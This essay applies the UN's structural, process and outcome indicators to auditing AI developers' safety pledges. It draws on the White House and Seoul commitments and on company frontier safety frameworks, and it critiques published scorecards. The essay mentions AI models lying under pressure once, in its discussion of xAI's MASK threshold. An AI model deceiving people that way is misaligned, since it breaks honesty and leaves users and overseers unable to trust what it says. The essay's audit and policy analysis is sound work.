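# Structural, process and outcome indicators for auditing AI developers' safety commitments

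## The three kinds of indicator and the safety pledges they would measure

United Nations human rights bodies use structural, process and outcome indicators to check whether states keep their treaty promises. A structural indicator records what a state has formally accepted, such as a law or an inspection body. A process indicator tracks what the state then does about it, and an outcome indicator measures the results for the people the treaty protects. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, developed the method in papers published in 2006 and 2008 and a guide published in 2012.

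Since 2023, companies that build advanced AI have publicly promised to test models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, report what they find and, in extreme cases, hold a model back. Like treaty obligations, these pledges state aims in general terms and leave the duty-bearer (the state or, here, the company) to decide how to meet them. To judge whether a developer has kept a pledge, an auditor needs criteria that the pledge seldom supplies. The UN method is a way to derive such criteria, though how well it carries over from states to companies is an open question.

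### Promises that a state may keep by degrees

The method mainly addresses a difficulty in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966 and which now has 174 parties. The treaty covers health, food, housing, education and similar matters. No poor country can deliver all of these at once, so Article 2 obliges each state to take steps, to the maximum of its available resources, towards realising the rights progressively. This principle of progressive realisation is sensible, but a government that would rather do little can easily use it as an excuse.

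The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the panel of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, limited that excuse in *General comment No. 3* (1990). It read Article 2 as a duty to move towards full realisation as quickly and effectively as possible. Some duties apply immediately, whatever a state's income: it must not discriminate, and within a reasonably short time it must begin to take steps that are "deliberate, concrete and targeted". It must also fully justify any deliberate step backwards. Every state also has minimum core obligations: if any significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic schooling, the state is on the face of it in breach. It can blame a lack of resources only if it shows that it made every effort to put those needs first.

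General comment No. 14, on the right to health (United Nations, 2000), draws the distinction a reviewer needs between states that are unable to comply and states that are unwilling. A state that is unwilling to use the maximum of its available resources is in violation, and a state that claims inability must justify the claim. The committee had also become stricter. In 1990 it had let a shortage of resources count in a state's favour when the state failed to meet its core duties, but now it held that nothing could excuse such a failure.

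Outcome figures alone cannot show whether a state is unable or unwilling to do better. Two countries may have the same rate of maternal deaths, one because it cannot pay for midwives and the other because its government spends the money elsewhere. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to look at which commitments each government accepted and what it did with the resources it had. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2011) attributes the greater progress on indicators for economic and social rights than for other rights to progressive realisation, because monitors needed tools to track change over time.

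### From hospitals to treaty monitoring

The division into three comes from medicine and is older than the human rights work. Avedis Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (2005, a reprint of a 1966 paper) reviewed how researchers judged whether doctors gave good care. Many looked at outcomes, such as how many patients recovered or died. Donabedian thought outcomes remained the final test, but he cautioned that much besides medicine affects whether a patient lives, that some results take decades to appear, and that a bad figure does not show where the fault lies.

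Other researchers examined the process of care. They asked whether the doctor had taken a proper history, ordered the right tests and chosen a treatment that the diagnosis justified. This approach assesses more directly whether doctors practise medicine properly, but its judgments are less stable and less final. Others studied structure, the setting where care takes place, including equipment, staff qualifications and administration. This information is concrete and fairly easy to get, but Donabedian thought the link between good facilities and good care often lacked solid evidence. His caution about outcomes applies especially to AI developers, whose pledges largely concern severe harms that are rare or have yet to happen.

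Paul Hunt, the UN's independent rapporteur on the right to health, proposed using the three labels in human rights monitoring. In *The right of everyone to enjoy the highest attainable standard* (2003), he noted that writers on health sorted indicators under headings such as performance, conduct, output, achievement and screening, and that the same indicator could appear under several of them. He suggested starting with structural, process and outcome indicators because people already seemed to understand the terms, and he pointed out that the World Health Organization's department for essential drugs used them routinely. The UN therefore probably took the terms from common usage in health work more than directly from Donabedian. Eibe Riedel, the vice-chair of the Covenant committee, agreed to use the same terms.

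Hunt also held that a health statistic becomes a right-to-health indicator only if it derives from a specific norm, matches that norm reasonably exactly, and is used to hold a duty-bearer to account. A figure meant to reflect everyone's right to the highest attainable standard of health fails because the norm is too vague. Hunt repeated the condition three years later in the United Nations' *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the right of everyone* (2006) and gave an example that meets it, the share of births attended by skilled health staff, which corresponds closely to the rights of mother and child to life and health. An indicator of whether a company published a promised report would meet the same condition, but an indicator of "trustworthy AI" would not.

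OHCHR then extended the scheme beyond health. It wrote its first paper, *Report on Indicators for Monitoring Compliance with International Human Rights Instruments* (2006), at the request of the chairs of the treaty bodies, the expert committees that each review states under one treaty. The paper offered sample tables for four rights, including the right to life and the right to judicial review of detention. By the time of its *Report on Indicators for Promoting and Monitoring the Implementation of Human Rights* (2008), OHCHR had tables for twelve rights and had discussed them in workshops with national officials, statisticians and non-governmental organisations. For each right, the office identifies a few distinct parts, or attributes, and then writes indicators for each.

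Human rights lawyers already divided a state's duties into respecting, protecting and fulfilling a right, and the office could have sorted its indicators the same way. It gave two reasons for choosing structural, process and outcome indicators instead. Policy-makers knew them from development work, and a single statistic often reflects more than one of the lawyers' three duties, so the indicators could not be sorted cleanly by duty.

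### What each kind measures

OHCHR's *Human Rights Indicators* (2012), the guide that consolidates this work, links structural indicators to commitments, process indicators to the efforts to meet them, and outcome indicators to the results of those efforts.

Structural indicators measure a state's commitment by the treaties it has ratified, its domestic laws and policies, and the institutions it has set up. Many take the form of a date or a yes-or-no question, and Hunt noted that a reviewer can easily collect them with a questionnaire. But he also noted that a constitution may contain a right to health that produces no successful lawsuit and that ministries ignore when making policy.

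Process indicators measure continuing effort. Examples include budgets, the coverage of public programmes and the share of complaints that an authority has redressed. OHCHR prefers indicators that count something tangible the effort produced over those that count money, because higher spending does not reliably bring better results.

Outcome indicators, such as literacy rates or reported miscarriages of justice, measure results. They tend to change slowly because each one reflects the effects of many processes. OHCHR compares them to stocks and process indicators to flows. For example, the number of people the authorities arbitrarily detain during a year is a flow, while the number still in arbitrary detention on the last day is a stock.

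Two of the examples below come from OHCHR's guide, and the one on maternal health comes from Hunt's 2003 report.

| Kind | Freedom from torture | Child nutrition | Maternal health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Date on which a code of conduct for law enforcement officials, with rules for interrogation, came into force | Time frame and coverage of a national policy on child health and nutrition | Whether the government has a national strategy to reduce maternal mortality |
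| Process | Share of custodial staff under formal investigation for abusing detainees | Share of schoolchildren who receive teaching on health and nutrition | Share of births with skilled health staff present |
| Outcome | Reported cases of torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment | Share of children under five who are underweight | Maternal deaths per 100,000 live births |

In the torture example, the code of conduct shows that a state has accepted a rule for interrogations, but not how it treats detainees. The share of custodial staff under investigation gives some idea of whether anyone enforces the code, and the number of reported cases gives some idea of whether detainees are safer. These indicators are most informative in combination. A steady number of reported cases with no investigations suggests that a state has a code but doesn't enforce it. Many reported cases alongside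 many investigations are harder to interpret, because abuse may be widespread or victims may have begun to trust the complaints system. OHCHR warned in 2008 that counts of reported violations can understate the true number and can make comparisons over time unreliable.

The link between the three kinds of indicator is a weak point of the method. OHCHR asks that each process indicator link a structural indicator to an outcome, preferably on the basis of evidence but at least through a conceptual argument. Yet in 2006 it had cautioned that the links might not be directly causal, because the result for one right can depend on how well a state protects others. The link is weak in the guide's nutrition example, where the process indicator covers teaching schoolchildren and the outcome is the weight of children under five. Most schoolchildren are too old to be in that group, so any effect of the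 teaching would have to come through their siblings or through the pupils' later role as parents.

Whether an indicator measures process or outcome also depends on the right or pledge being assessed. The share of people with health insurance is a process indicator for the right to health and an outcome indicator for the right to social security. Similarly, a published safety report could be an outcome indicator for a pledge to be transparent but only a process indicator for a pledge to prevent harm. An auditor therefore has to decide what each pledge was meant to achieve before classifying its indicators.

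### The pledges that AI developers have made

Seven companies made the first large set of pledges in July 2023, as voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the firm attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what new models can and cannot do. Finally, they would research societal risks such as bias, and develop AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir,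 joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Some of these commitments are much easier to audit than others. The reporting commitment covers every significant new public release within its scope and lists what a report should contain, including the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests. The societal risk commitment requires companies to "prioritize" research and empower their trust and safety teams, and it is hard to think of evidence that would prove a breach. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, for which the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples.

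The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul led by the British and South Korean governments. The copy in the policy archive AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists 16 companies. The UK government's document of the same title (2024) records that others joined later, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and say what they would do if a model crossed one. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below those thresholds.

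Under a definition at the end of the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which comes close to providing for audits. The signatories also allowed themselves to change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they explain the changes publicly, and to withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or expose commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

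Three companies had such frameworks before the Seoul summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares the August 2024 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three describe how a model might cause catastrophe, for instance by helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. The companies commit to checking whether a model is close to being capable of such harm, and they set out security measures for that case. These documents matter more to an auditor than the summit texts because in them each developer says what it will do and when.

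The Covenant's distinction between inability and unwillingness is also useful for judging developers, who can plead that they lack the means. The White House text calls the evaluation of models an open area of scientific inquiry, and the Seoul signatories point to the evolving state of the science. But unlike a state, which cannot choose to have no sick people to care for, a developer can nearly always choose not to release a model. The Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot reduce therefore resembles a strict core duty, for which lack of means is no excuse. The comparison is only about method, since the Covenant binds states and borrowing its indicators gives companies no new legal obligations.

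The companies at the White House intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and laws have begun to require some of what companies promised. The clearest case is the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation now makes use of these documents. Where a disclosure law requires a framework, publishing one is no longer voluntary. An auditor needs to record which parts of a pledge have become legal duties, because conduct the law requires is weaker evidence of a company's own commitment than the same conduct done voluntarily.

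### Auditing a pledge and evaluating a model

An evaluation of a model measures what the model can do or how it behaves, for example whether it gives real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. An audit of a pledge checks whether the company did what it promised, so its result can differ from the evaluation's. A developer that tests thoroughly, finds a dangerous ability and publishes the finding has kept its pledge on testing and reporting, even though the model did badly. Another may release a harmless model without the report it promised. Donabedian saw the same ambiguity in medicine, where a patient's recovery reflects both what medical science can do and how carefully the doctor applied it.

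The Seoul signatories made a similar distinction when they agreed to explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. Model evaluations address the risks. An audit of a pledge checks adherence, using evaluations as evidence that testing took place and of what the company knew when it decided to release the model.

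*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* mainly assesses adequacy, scoring the frameworks of twelve developers against a common set of criteria. The median score was 18 per cent, and a company that adopted every leading practice already used by its peers would score 54 per cent. The assessors also found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. In the UN's terms, most of this is structural evidence, because it concerns what a developer has formally accepted. No published audit appears to have applied all three kinds of indicator to an AI safety pledge, covering the developer's conduct and its results as well as the text of the promise.

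## Breaking a pledge into parts that can be measured

An auditor has to settle what a developer promised before choosing what to measure. The auditor first divides the pledge into attributes, as OHCHR does with each human right. Someone then has to decide what the vaguer words mean, and AI pledges rarely name anyone with the authority to decide.

### How the UN divides a right

OHCHR follows three rules, as far as is feasible, when choosing the attributes of a right. First, it reads the whole legal standard so that the attributes leave nothing out. Second, it keeps the attributes few, but makes sure that together they capture the essence of the right and that their wording helps in finding indicators. Third, it chooses attributes that don't overlap. For the rights OHCHR has worked through, about four attributes are usually enough.

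The right to health has five. OHCHR began with Article 12 of the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights and the matching article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It then read the relevant articles of six other treaties, along with comments in which three treaty bodies had explained what the right involves. From these it drew the following attributes:

- sexual and reproductive health
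- child mortality and health care
- the natural and occupational environment
- the prevention, treatment and control of diseases
- access to health facilities and essential medicines

The attribute on child mortality closely follows Article 12, which requires states to reduce stillbirths and infant deaths. The attribute on sexual and reproductive health draws more on the treaty bodies' explanation that people should be free to decide whether and when to have children. Governments can measure each attribute with figures such as the share of children who are vaccinated.

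The rule against overlap is hard to keep. Vaccination could belong under either child health or disease prevention, and OHCHR places it under child health. The choice matters little as long as the vaccination rate appears only once. If an auditor counts the same fact under two attributes, the duty-bearer gets credit or blame for it twice.

OHCHR also decided against using the same general headings, such as availability, accessibility and quality, for every economic and social right. These principles describe how a state should provide goods and services, but they do not replace what a particular article promises, and "adequate" means something different for food than for housing. Similarly, if an auditor sorted every AI pledge under transparency and accountability, a promise to protect model weights from theft would lose most of its content.

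Once experts have checked the attributes of a right, OHCHR regards them as valid for most countries, because the right is universal. It expects the indicators to vary more, especially process indicators, which depend on each country's programmes and institutions. By the same reasoning, auditors should assess every company that signed the Seoul commitments on the same attributes, but the process indicators could differ between a company that publishes its model weights and one that does not.

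### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far to turn an AI pledge into indicators. It uses 30 excerpts from the eight 2023 commitments as yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on them: the 15 that signed in 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

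The team looked only at material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, safety frameworks and blog posts. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so that each company controlled the evidence about itself. They searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company earned a point if its documents showed it had met the indicator. A zero means only that the team found no adequate public evidence, so a company could score zero for something it had done but not disclosed.

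OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent (25 of the 30 points). Apple, which had signed less than six months earlier, scored lowest, with 13.3 per cent. The average was 53.3 per cent and the median 50. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, it is hard to tell from the scores whether signing changed what a company did.

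| White House commitment | Indicators | Selected result |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | Two companies tested for every kind of risk that the text lists |
| Information sharing | 4 | Two companies shared non-public information with the government |
| Model weight security | 3 | Average of 17 per cent; eleven companies scored zero |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | Average of 34.4 per cent; eight companies scored zero |
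| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | Average of 92.2 per cent, partly because companies with no audio or visual models passed automatically |
| Public reporting | 7 | All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | Two companies showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | No company showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |

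The company scores in the paper average 52.5 per cent, not the stated 53.3, probably because Adobe's score is misprinted. It appears as 36.7 per cent, between 50.0 and 43.4 in a list that otherwise runs in descending order, and a score of 50.0 would restore the stated average. The paper also gives two averages for model weight security, 17 and 22.9 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators, so the average cannot exceed 20.8 per cent and the higher figure must be wrong.

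### What the questions miss and what they repeat

OHCHR's rules are a useful check on the work of Wang and colleagues, although the team did not set out to follow them. The commitment on societal risks lists five things that companies will do: empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy, protect children, and work "to proactively manage the risks of AI". The team wrote no indicator for managing risks, arguably the most important item on the list. The commitment's title also mentions harmful bias and discrimination, which have no indicator of their own. An exhaustive reading would have caught both omissions, even if the auditor then decided the words were too vague to score.

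The indicators for model weight security overlap. They cover cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Limiting access is both an ordinary part of cybersecurity and a defence against insiders, so one good access policy could count towards more than one indicator. An auditor might do better to divide this commitment by who could steal the weights, with one attribute for outsiders and another for employees.

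Taking indicators directly from the text also lets the drafters' style affect the result. Public reporting has seven indicators and third-party reporting has two, mainly because the White House listed the contents of a safety report in detail. Nothing in the commitments suggests that public reporting is more than three times as important as rewarding people who find flaws.

A full reading of the pledge has to include its scope, which changed between signings. The July 2023 text covered only models beyond the industry frontier, but for the September signatories the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model. A company that trails its rivals could therefore release a model that the September text covers but the July text does not. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, a reasonable compromise that does not quite match either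 version.

### How often the scorers agreed

Two members of the team independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent), and the whole team discussed the other 117 and settled on a final score for each. Wang and colleagues describe the initial agreement as substantial.

Two people who answer yes-or-no questions will often agree by luck, however, and the raw percentage makes no allowance for this. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for comparing two scorers, does. It takes the share of cases on which they agreed, *p*ₒ, and the share on which they would agree by chance, *p*ₑ, if each gave the same number of yeses but scattered them at random:

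κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 when the scorers always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues report raw percentage agreement but not kappa, though their results allow a rough estimate of it. About 53 per cent of the final scores were yes. If each scorer had also said yes 53 per cent of the time, both would have said yes by chance in 28 per cent of cases (0.53 × 0.53) and no in 22 per cent (0.47 × 0.47). Chance agreement would then be about 50 per cent, and kappa would be (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or roughly 0.5. If each scorer's share of yeses were anywhere between 40 and 65 per cent, kappa would still lie between about 0.46 and 0.54.

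This means the scorers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. That counts as moderate agreement on a widely used scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, where substantial agreement starts above 0.6.

The 117 disputed cases come to about seven of the 30 indicators for each company, and each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for such disputes to explain. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, which scored 80.0 per cent, is only one indicator, and another team could easily have ranked them the other way round.

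Wang and colleagues identify ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement, along with differences in how much detail companies published. They found the indicators on societal risks especially hard to judge. A company might "advance privacy" by publishing research, collecting less data from users or letting them delete their conversations, and the wording leaves unclear whether one of these is enough. Protecting children could mean stopping a model from generating abusive images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot.

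OHCHR distinguishes fact-based indicators, which anyone can in principle check by observation, from judgement-based indicators, which record somebody's assessment. Whether a company has published the results of its safety evaluations is mostly a matter of fact, but whether it has advanced privacy is a matter of judgement, even if the answer has to be yes or no. OHCHR prefers fact-based indicators where there is a choice, partly because the parties to a review are more likely to accept them.

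The researchers clarified vague wording by writing more specific criteria as disagreements came up. For example, to get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Because the researchers developed the criteria during the scoring, the 75.6 per cent figure does not measure how well the finished version works. An auditor could test that version by giving it to two new scorers and reporting their agreement for each indicator, which would also reveal which parts of the pledge are too vague to use.

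Scorers can agree perfectly and still be wrong. The team credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct seemed to contradict them. Meta therefore earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two scorers who apply this rule will agree about Meta, but a reader may still doubt that it has kept its promise.

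### Who decides what a pledge means

The committee that monitors each human rights treaty publishes general comments, which explain what an article requires, and OHCHR relied on them heavily when it chose attributes. The comments do not bind states as the treaty does, but they carry weight because the committees that write them also review states' reports. OHCHR expects indicators, in turn, to help the committees develop their interpretations further.

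Most AI pledges have no equivalent guidance on how to interpret them. The White House commitments are three pages long, and Wang and colleagues had to score them without further clarification from the White House. At least four parties could provide that guidance.

A developer knows best what it meant by a pledge. Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments and the actions it has taken on each, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. But a developer also benefits from interpreting its pledges leniently. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the scorers required more than public disclosure. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, without saying that the programme covered its AI systems.

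In *Human Rights Indicators in Global Governance*, a draft written with the anthropologist AnnJanette Rosga, Satterthwaite (2008) recounted that the UN committee monitoring the Covenant at first tried to create indicators and apply them itself. Later it asked states to choose their own indicators and only reviewed them. Rosga and Satterthwaite thought the committee was then partly checking states' own monitoring instead of doing its real task, judging whether people enjoyed their rights. An auditor who accepts a developer's definitions and checks only whether the developer met them runs the same risk.

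The government that received the pledge is a more independent choice. The White House had enough authority over its commitments to change their scope between July and September 2023. But the administration that obtained them left office in January 2025. Its successor did not cancel them, but it is not clear that any official still has the job of explaining them. The Seoul commitments had two host governments and companies from several countries, so it is even less clear whom to ask.

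A standards body could publish one interpretation of a pledge for all signatories and update it as practice changes. The Frontier Model Forum already does something close to this in technical reports meant partly to help companies keep their voluntary commitments. Its members have the expertise, but they would be interpreting their own promises. A body that also included governments, independent researchers and civil society groups would be more credible, though probably slower.

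When nobody else has interpreted a pledge, the auditor has to. Wang and colleagues say that their criteria reflect their own reading, and that they aimed for a "minimum viable standard for public accountability". The drawback is that the same people write the rule and apply it. A second auditor may write a different rule, so the two could reach opposite results on the same pledge even if they agree on all the facts.

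For now, the auditor is probably the best choice to interpret the pledge, provided that the interpretation works like a general comment. It should be public, apply to every signatory, and exist before the auditor looks at any company's evidence. The developer and the receiving government should be able to object to it but not veto it. OHCHR recommended a similar order in 2006, with general agreement on the indicators before anyone sets performance benchmarks. The auditor should read safety frameworks more strictly, because the developer writes the whole text and can revise it at any time. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, and an auditor could reasonably do the same.

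### Choosing indicators as a policy decision

Some human rights scholars object to the whole exercise, arguing that the choice of indicators is a political decision that looks like a technical one. In *A Quiet Exercise of Power*, the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry (2015) observed that national and global elites, rather than local communities, usually define the categories that statisticians count, and that these categories reflect the existing inequality between rich and poor nations.

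Rosga and Satterthwaite (2009) warned in *The Trust in Indicators* that compliance indicators tend to close off participation and democratic dispute unless their designers take care to prevent this. Their earlier draft explains that because an indicator seems to turn a judgement into a measurement, people who disagree about what a government owes its citizens can end up arguing about the quality of the data. Ease of measurement also tends to take priority over an accurate assessment of what the government has done.

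Both effects are visible in the scoring of the White House commitments. The item with no indicator, managing the risks of AI, is also among the hardest to measure. The criterion for trust and safety teams requires a team to have resources or authority as well as a name. This is a policy position about how a company should organise its safety work, though many people would share it. A company that fails the test sees only a zero unless it looks up the criteria.

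However, Rosga and Satterthwaite did not conclude that monitors should give up indicators. They were largely sceptical at first, but changed their minds as they watched UN officials and human rights groups become more cautious and consult more widely. They also pointed out that giving up numbers would not resolve the underlying uncertainty over who has the authority to judge a state. Arguments over indicators can at least bring that uncertainty into the open. In a later chapter, *Measuring Human Rights* (2012), they suggested that indicators may help the public put pressure on governments.

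This defence applies well to AI companies. Wang and colleagues published all 480 scores with the reasons and sources for each, so a company or a critic can dispute any of them. Before that, the public mostly had the companies' own statements that they were keeping their promises.

OHCHR concedes much of the criticism. In her foreword to the 2012 guide, Navi Pillay, then the High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote that devising an indicator is not a value-neutral exercise. She added that indicators should inform deeper qualitative and judicial assessments, not replace them, and are unsuitable for ranking states. OHCHR also tries to show where judgement comes in by supplying metadata sheets, which record how to define and calculate an indicator and what its limits are. According to the sheet on national policies for reproductive health, some countries cover the subject only within a general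 health policy, and the assessor may then have to make "a judgement call". Readers would learn more from a similar note on "advance privacy" than from the score.

OHCHR also recommends that the groups described by the data should help decide what to collect, both as a matter of principle and because their involvement makes the data more relevant and accurate. It advises that an independent institution, such as a national human rights commission, should lead in interpreting the results.

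For some AI pledges, it is fairly clear whom to consult. Security researchers know whether a bug bounty programme is usable and whether a company is likely to threaten them with legal action, and child-protection groups can say which safeguards matter most to them. Deciding whom to consult is much harder for pledges about biological weapons or large cyberattacks, which could affect almost everyone, because no particular group represents the people at risk. For these pledges, an auditor can publish the draft indicators for open comment and explain which suggestions it rejected, although the respondents are likely to be specialists and the companies themselves.

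## Writing structural indicators from a developer's policies

An auditor can write the structural indicators after dividing a pledge into attributes and defining its terms. Their main source is the developer's safety framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, so an indicator that records only whether a framework exists no longer distinguishes most leading developers from one another.

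### Recording more than existence

OHCHR's structural indicators often record more than a yes or no, such as a policy's coverage or the date a rule came into force. An auditor of AI pledges should also record who makes the decision, who can overrule that person, and under what conditions the company can change the policy.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is useful for testing structural indicators. OpenAI satisfies a weak indicator such as "The developer has a policy on halting the development of dangerous models". A stronger one would be "Date in force and coverage of a rule that halts development at a stated capability threshold, with the named decision-maker, any power to override, and the conditions for amendment". The entries below come from passages in METR's comparison of published policies and in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded review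 of nine companies.

| Detail | Entry for OpenAI's halting rule |
|---|---|
| Date | Version 2, April 2025 |
| Models covered | Models that reach the "Critical" threshold for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
| Required action | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
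| Power to override | Leadership can reject the advice of the internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee can reverse leadership's decision |
| Amendment | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, overall risk must not rise, and its own safeguards must stay more protective |

Unlike a bare "yes", the longer entry shows that the final decision belongs to an executive whose company would bear the cost of halting, and that a competitor's conduct can loosen the rule.

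Companies that look alike on the weak indicator differ in these same details. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final determination, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with rivals' risks. Meta gives the decision to its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk, and does not specify the board's power over deployment. Google DeepMind names several councils that may review a response plan, but does not say which of them decides. xAI's framework identifies no decision-maker.

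A precisely worded commitment can still set a low standard. xAI's conditions for deploying a system include a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. An auditor could check this easily, but a model could lie in nearly half the test cases and still pass. The indicator should therefore record what the threshold is, as well as whether the company has set one.

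### Grading the frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for judging these documents, and appeared when only four companies had published one. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete.

| Category | Criteria | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness: would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness | 7 |
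| Adherence: will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff responsible | 9 |
| Assurance: can outsiders tell? | Transparency, external scrutiny | 5 |

Graders mark each criterion from A to F. They can do so through a survey, an audit with access to confidential information, or a Delphi study, in which experts discuss their grades and may then revise them. Alaga and colleagues advised against a single overall grade, because a framework that fails on credibility and robustness shouldn't be praised for doing well on other criteria. They also acknowledged that graders may disagree about such abstract criteria.

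An auditor who wants to keep the three kinds of indicator apart needs to sort the rubric's items. They cover both whether a framework says who is responsible for it, which is structural, and whether those people have enough time and money, which is a matter of conduct. A company also earns credit on the revisions indicator for regularly reviewing and updating its framework, even if the updates weaken its commitments.

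METR compares frameworks without grading them. In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, it looks for nine elements in twelve policies and quotes the relevant passages. All twelve policies include safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The quotations are often more informative than the counts. For example, METR counts OpenAI's policy among the nine with conditions for halting deployment, but one of the passages it quotes gives OpenAI's leadership the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

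*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, has the most detailed scores. SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Discretionary wording ("we may consider") scored lower than a firm promise. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8.

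The gap between ordinary and best practice was widest in risk governance, which includes decision-making, audit and board oversight. The median score was 20 per cent, but a company that adopted the best provision from each of its peers would score 75 per cent. A company that did the same for risk analysis and evaluation would score only 39 per cent. Companies could therefore improve their governance by adopting one another's provisions, but none has a good method for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

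These scores have some weaknesses. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, which came third. The researchers disclose this, but an outside grader would have been better. One researcher scored each criterion first and two others reviewed the results, so the study, unlike the double scoring by Wang and colleagues, does not measure how often independent scorers would agree. The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. SaferAI placed Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

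The more recent July 2026 index uses SaferAI's categories, but its expert reviewers assign letter grades at their own discretion. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Of the four companies with no framework of their own, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, only slightly below xAI's grade, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

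### What formal commitments predict

All these grades measure the quality of a developer's promises. They don't show whether better promises lead to better conduct, a question human rights researchers have studied for longer than anyone has studied AI pledges.

Oona Hathaway, a legal scholar, published the best-known early test in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002). She used data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. On average, countries that had ratified treaties had better records than those that hadn't. But once she allowed for other influences, such as wealth and war, ratification often had no clear association with better practices, and sometimes it was associated with worse ones. The results were more favourable for full democracies.

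Hathaway's explanation was that ratifying a treaty expresses a position as well as creating a duty. Where monitoring is weak, a government can get credit for the position without changing its behaviour, and ratification may even reduce the pressure on it to change.

Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), a study of government repression around the world from 1976 to 1999. They found that governments often ratified treaties as window dressing, and that ratification did not reduce repression and was sometimes associated with more of it. But countries whose citizens had more links to international non-governmental organisations tended to have better records. They concluded that the treaties helped indirectly, by giving activists a standard to hold governments to.

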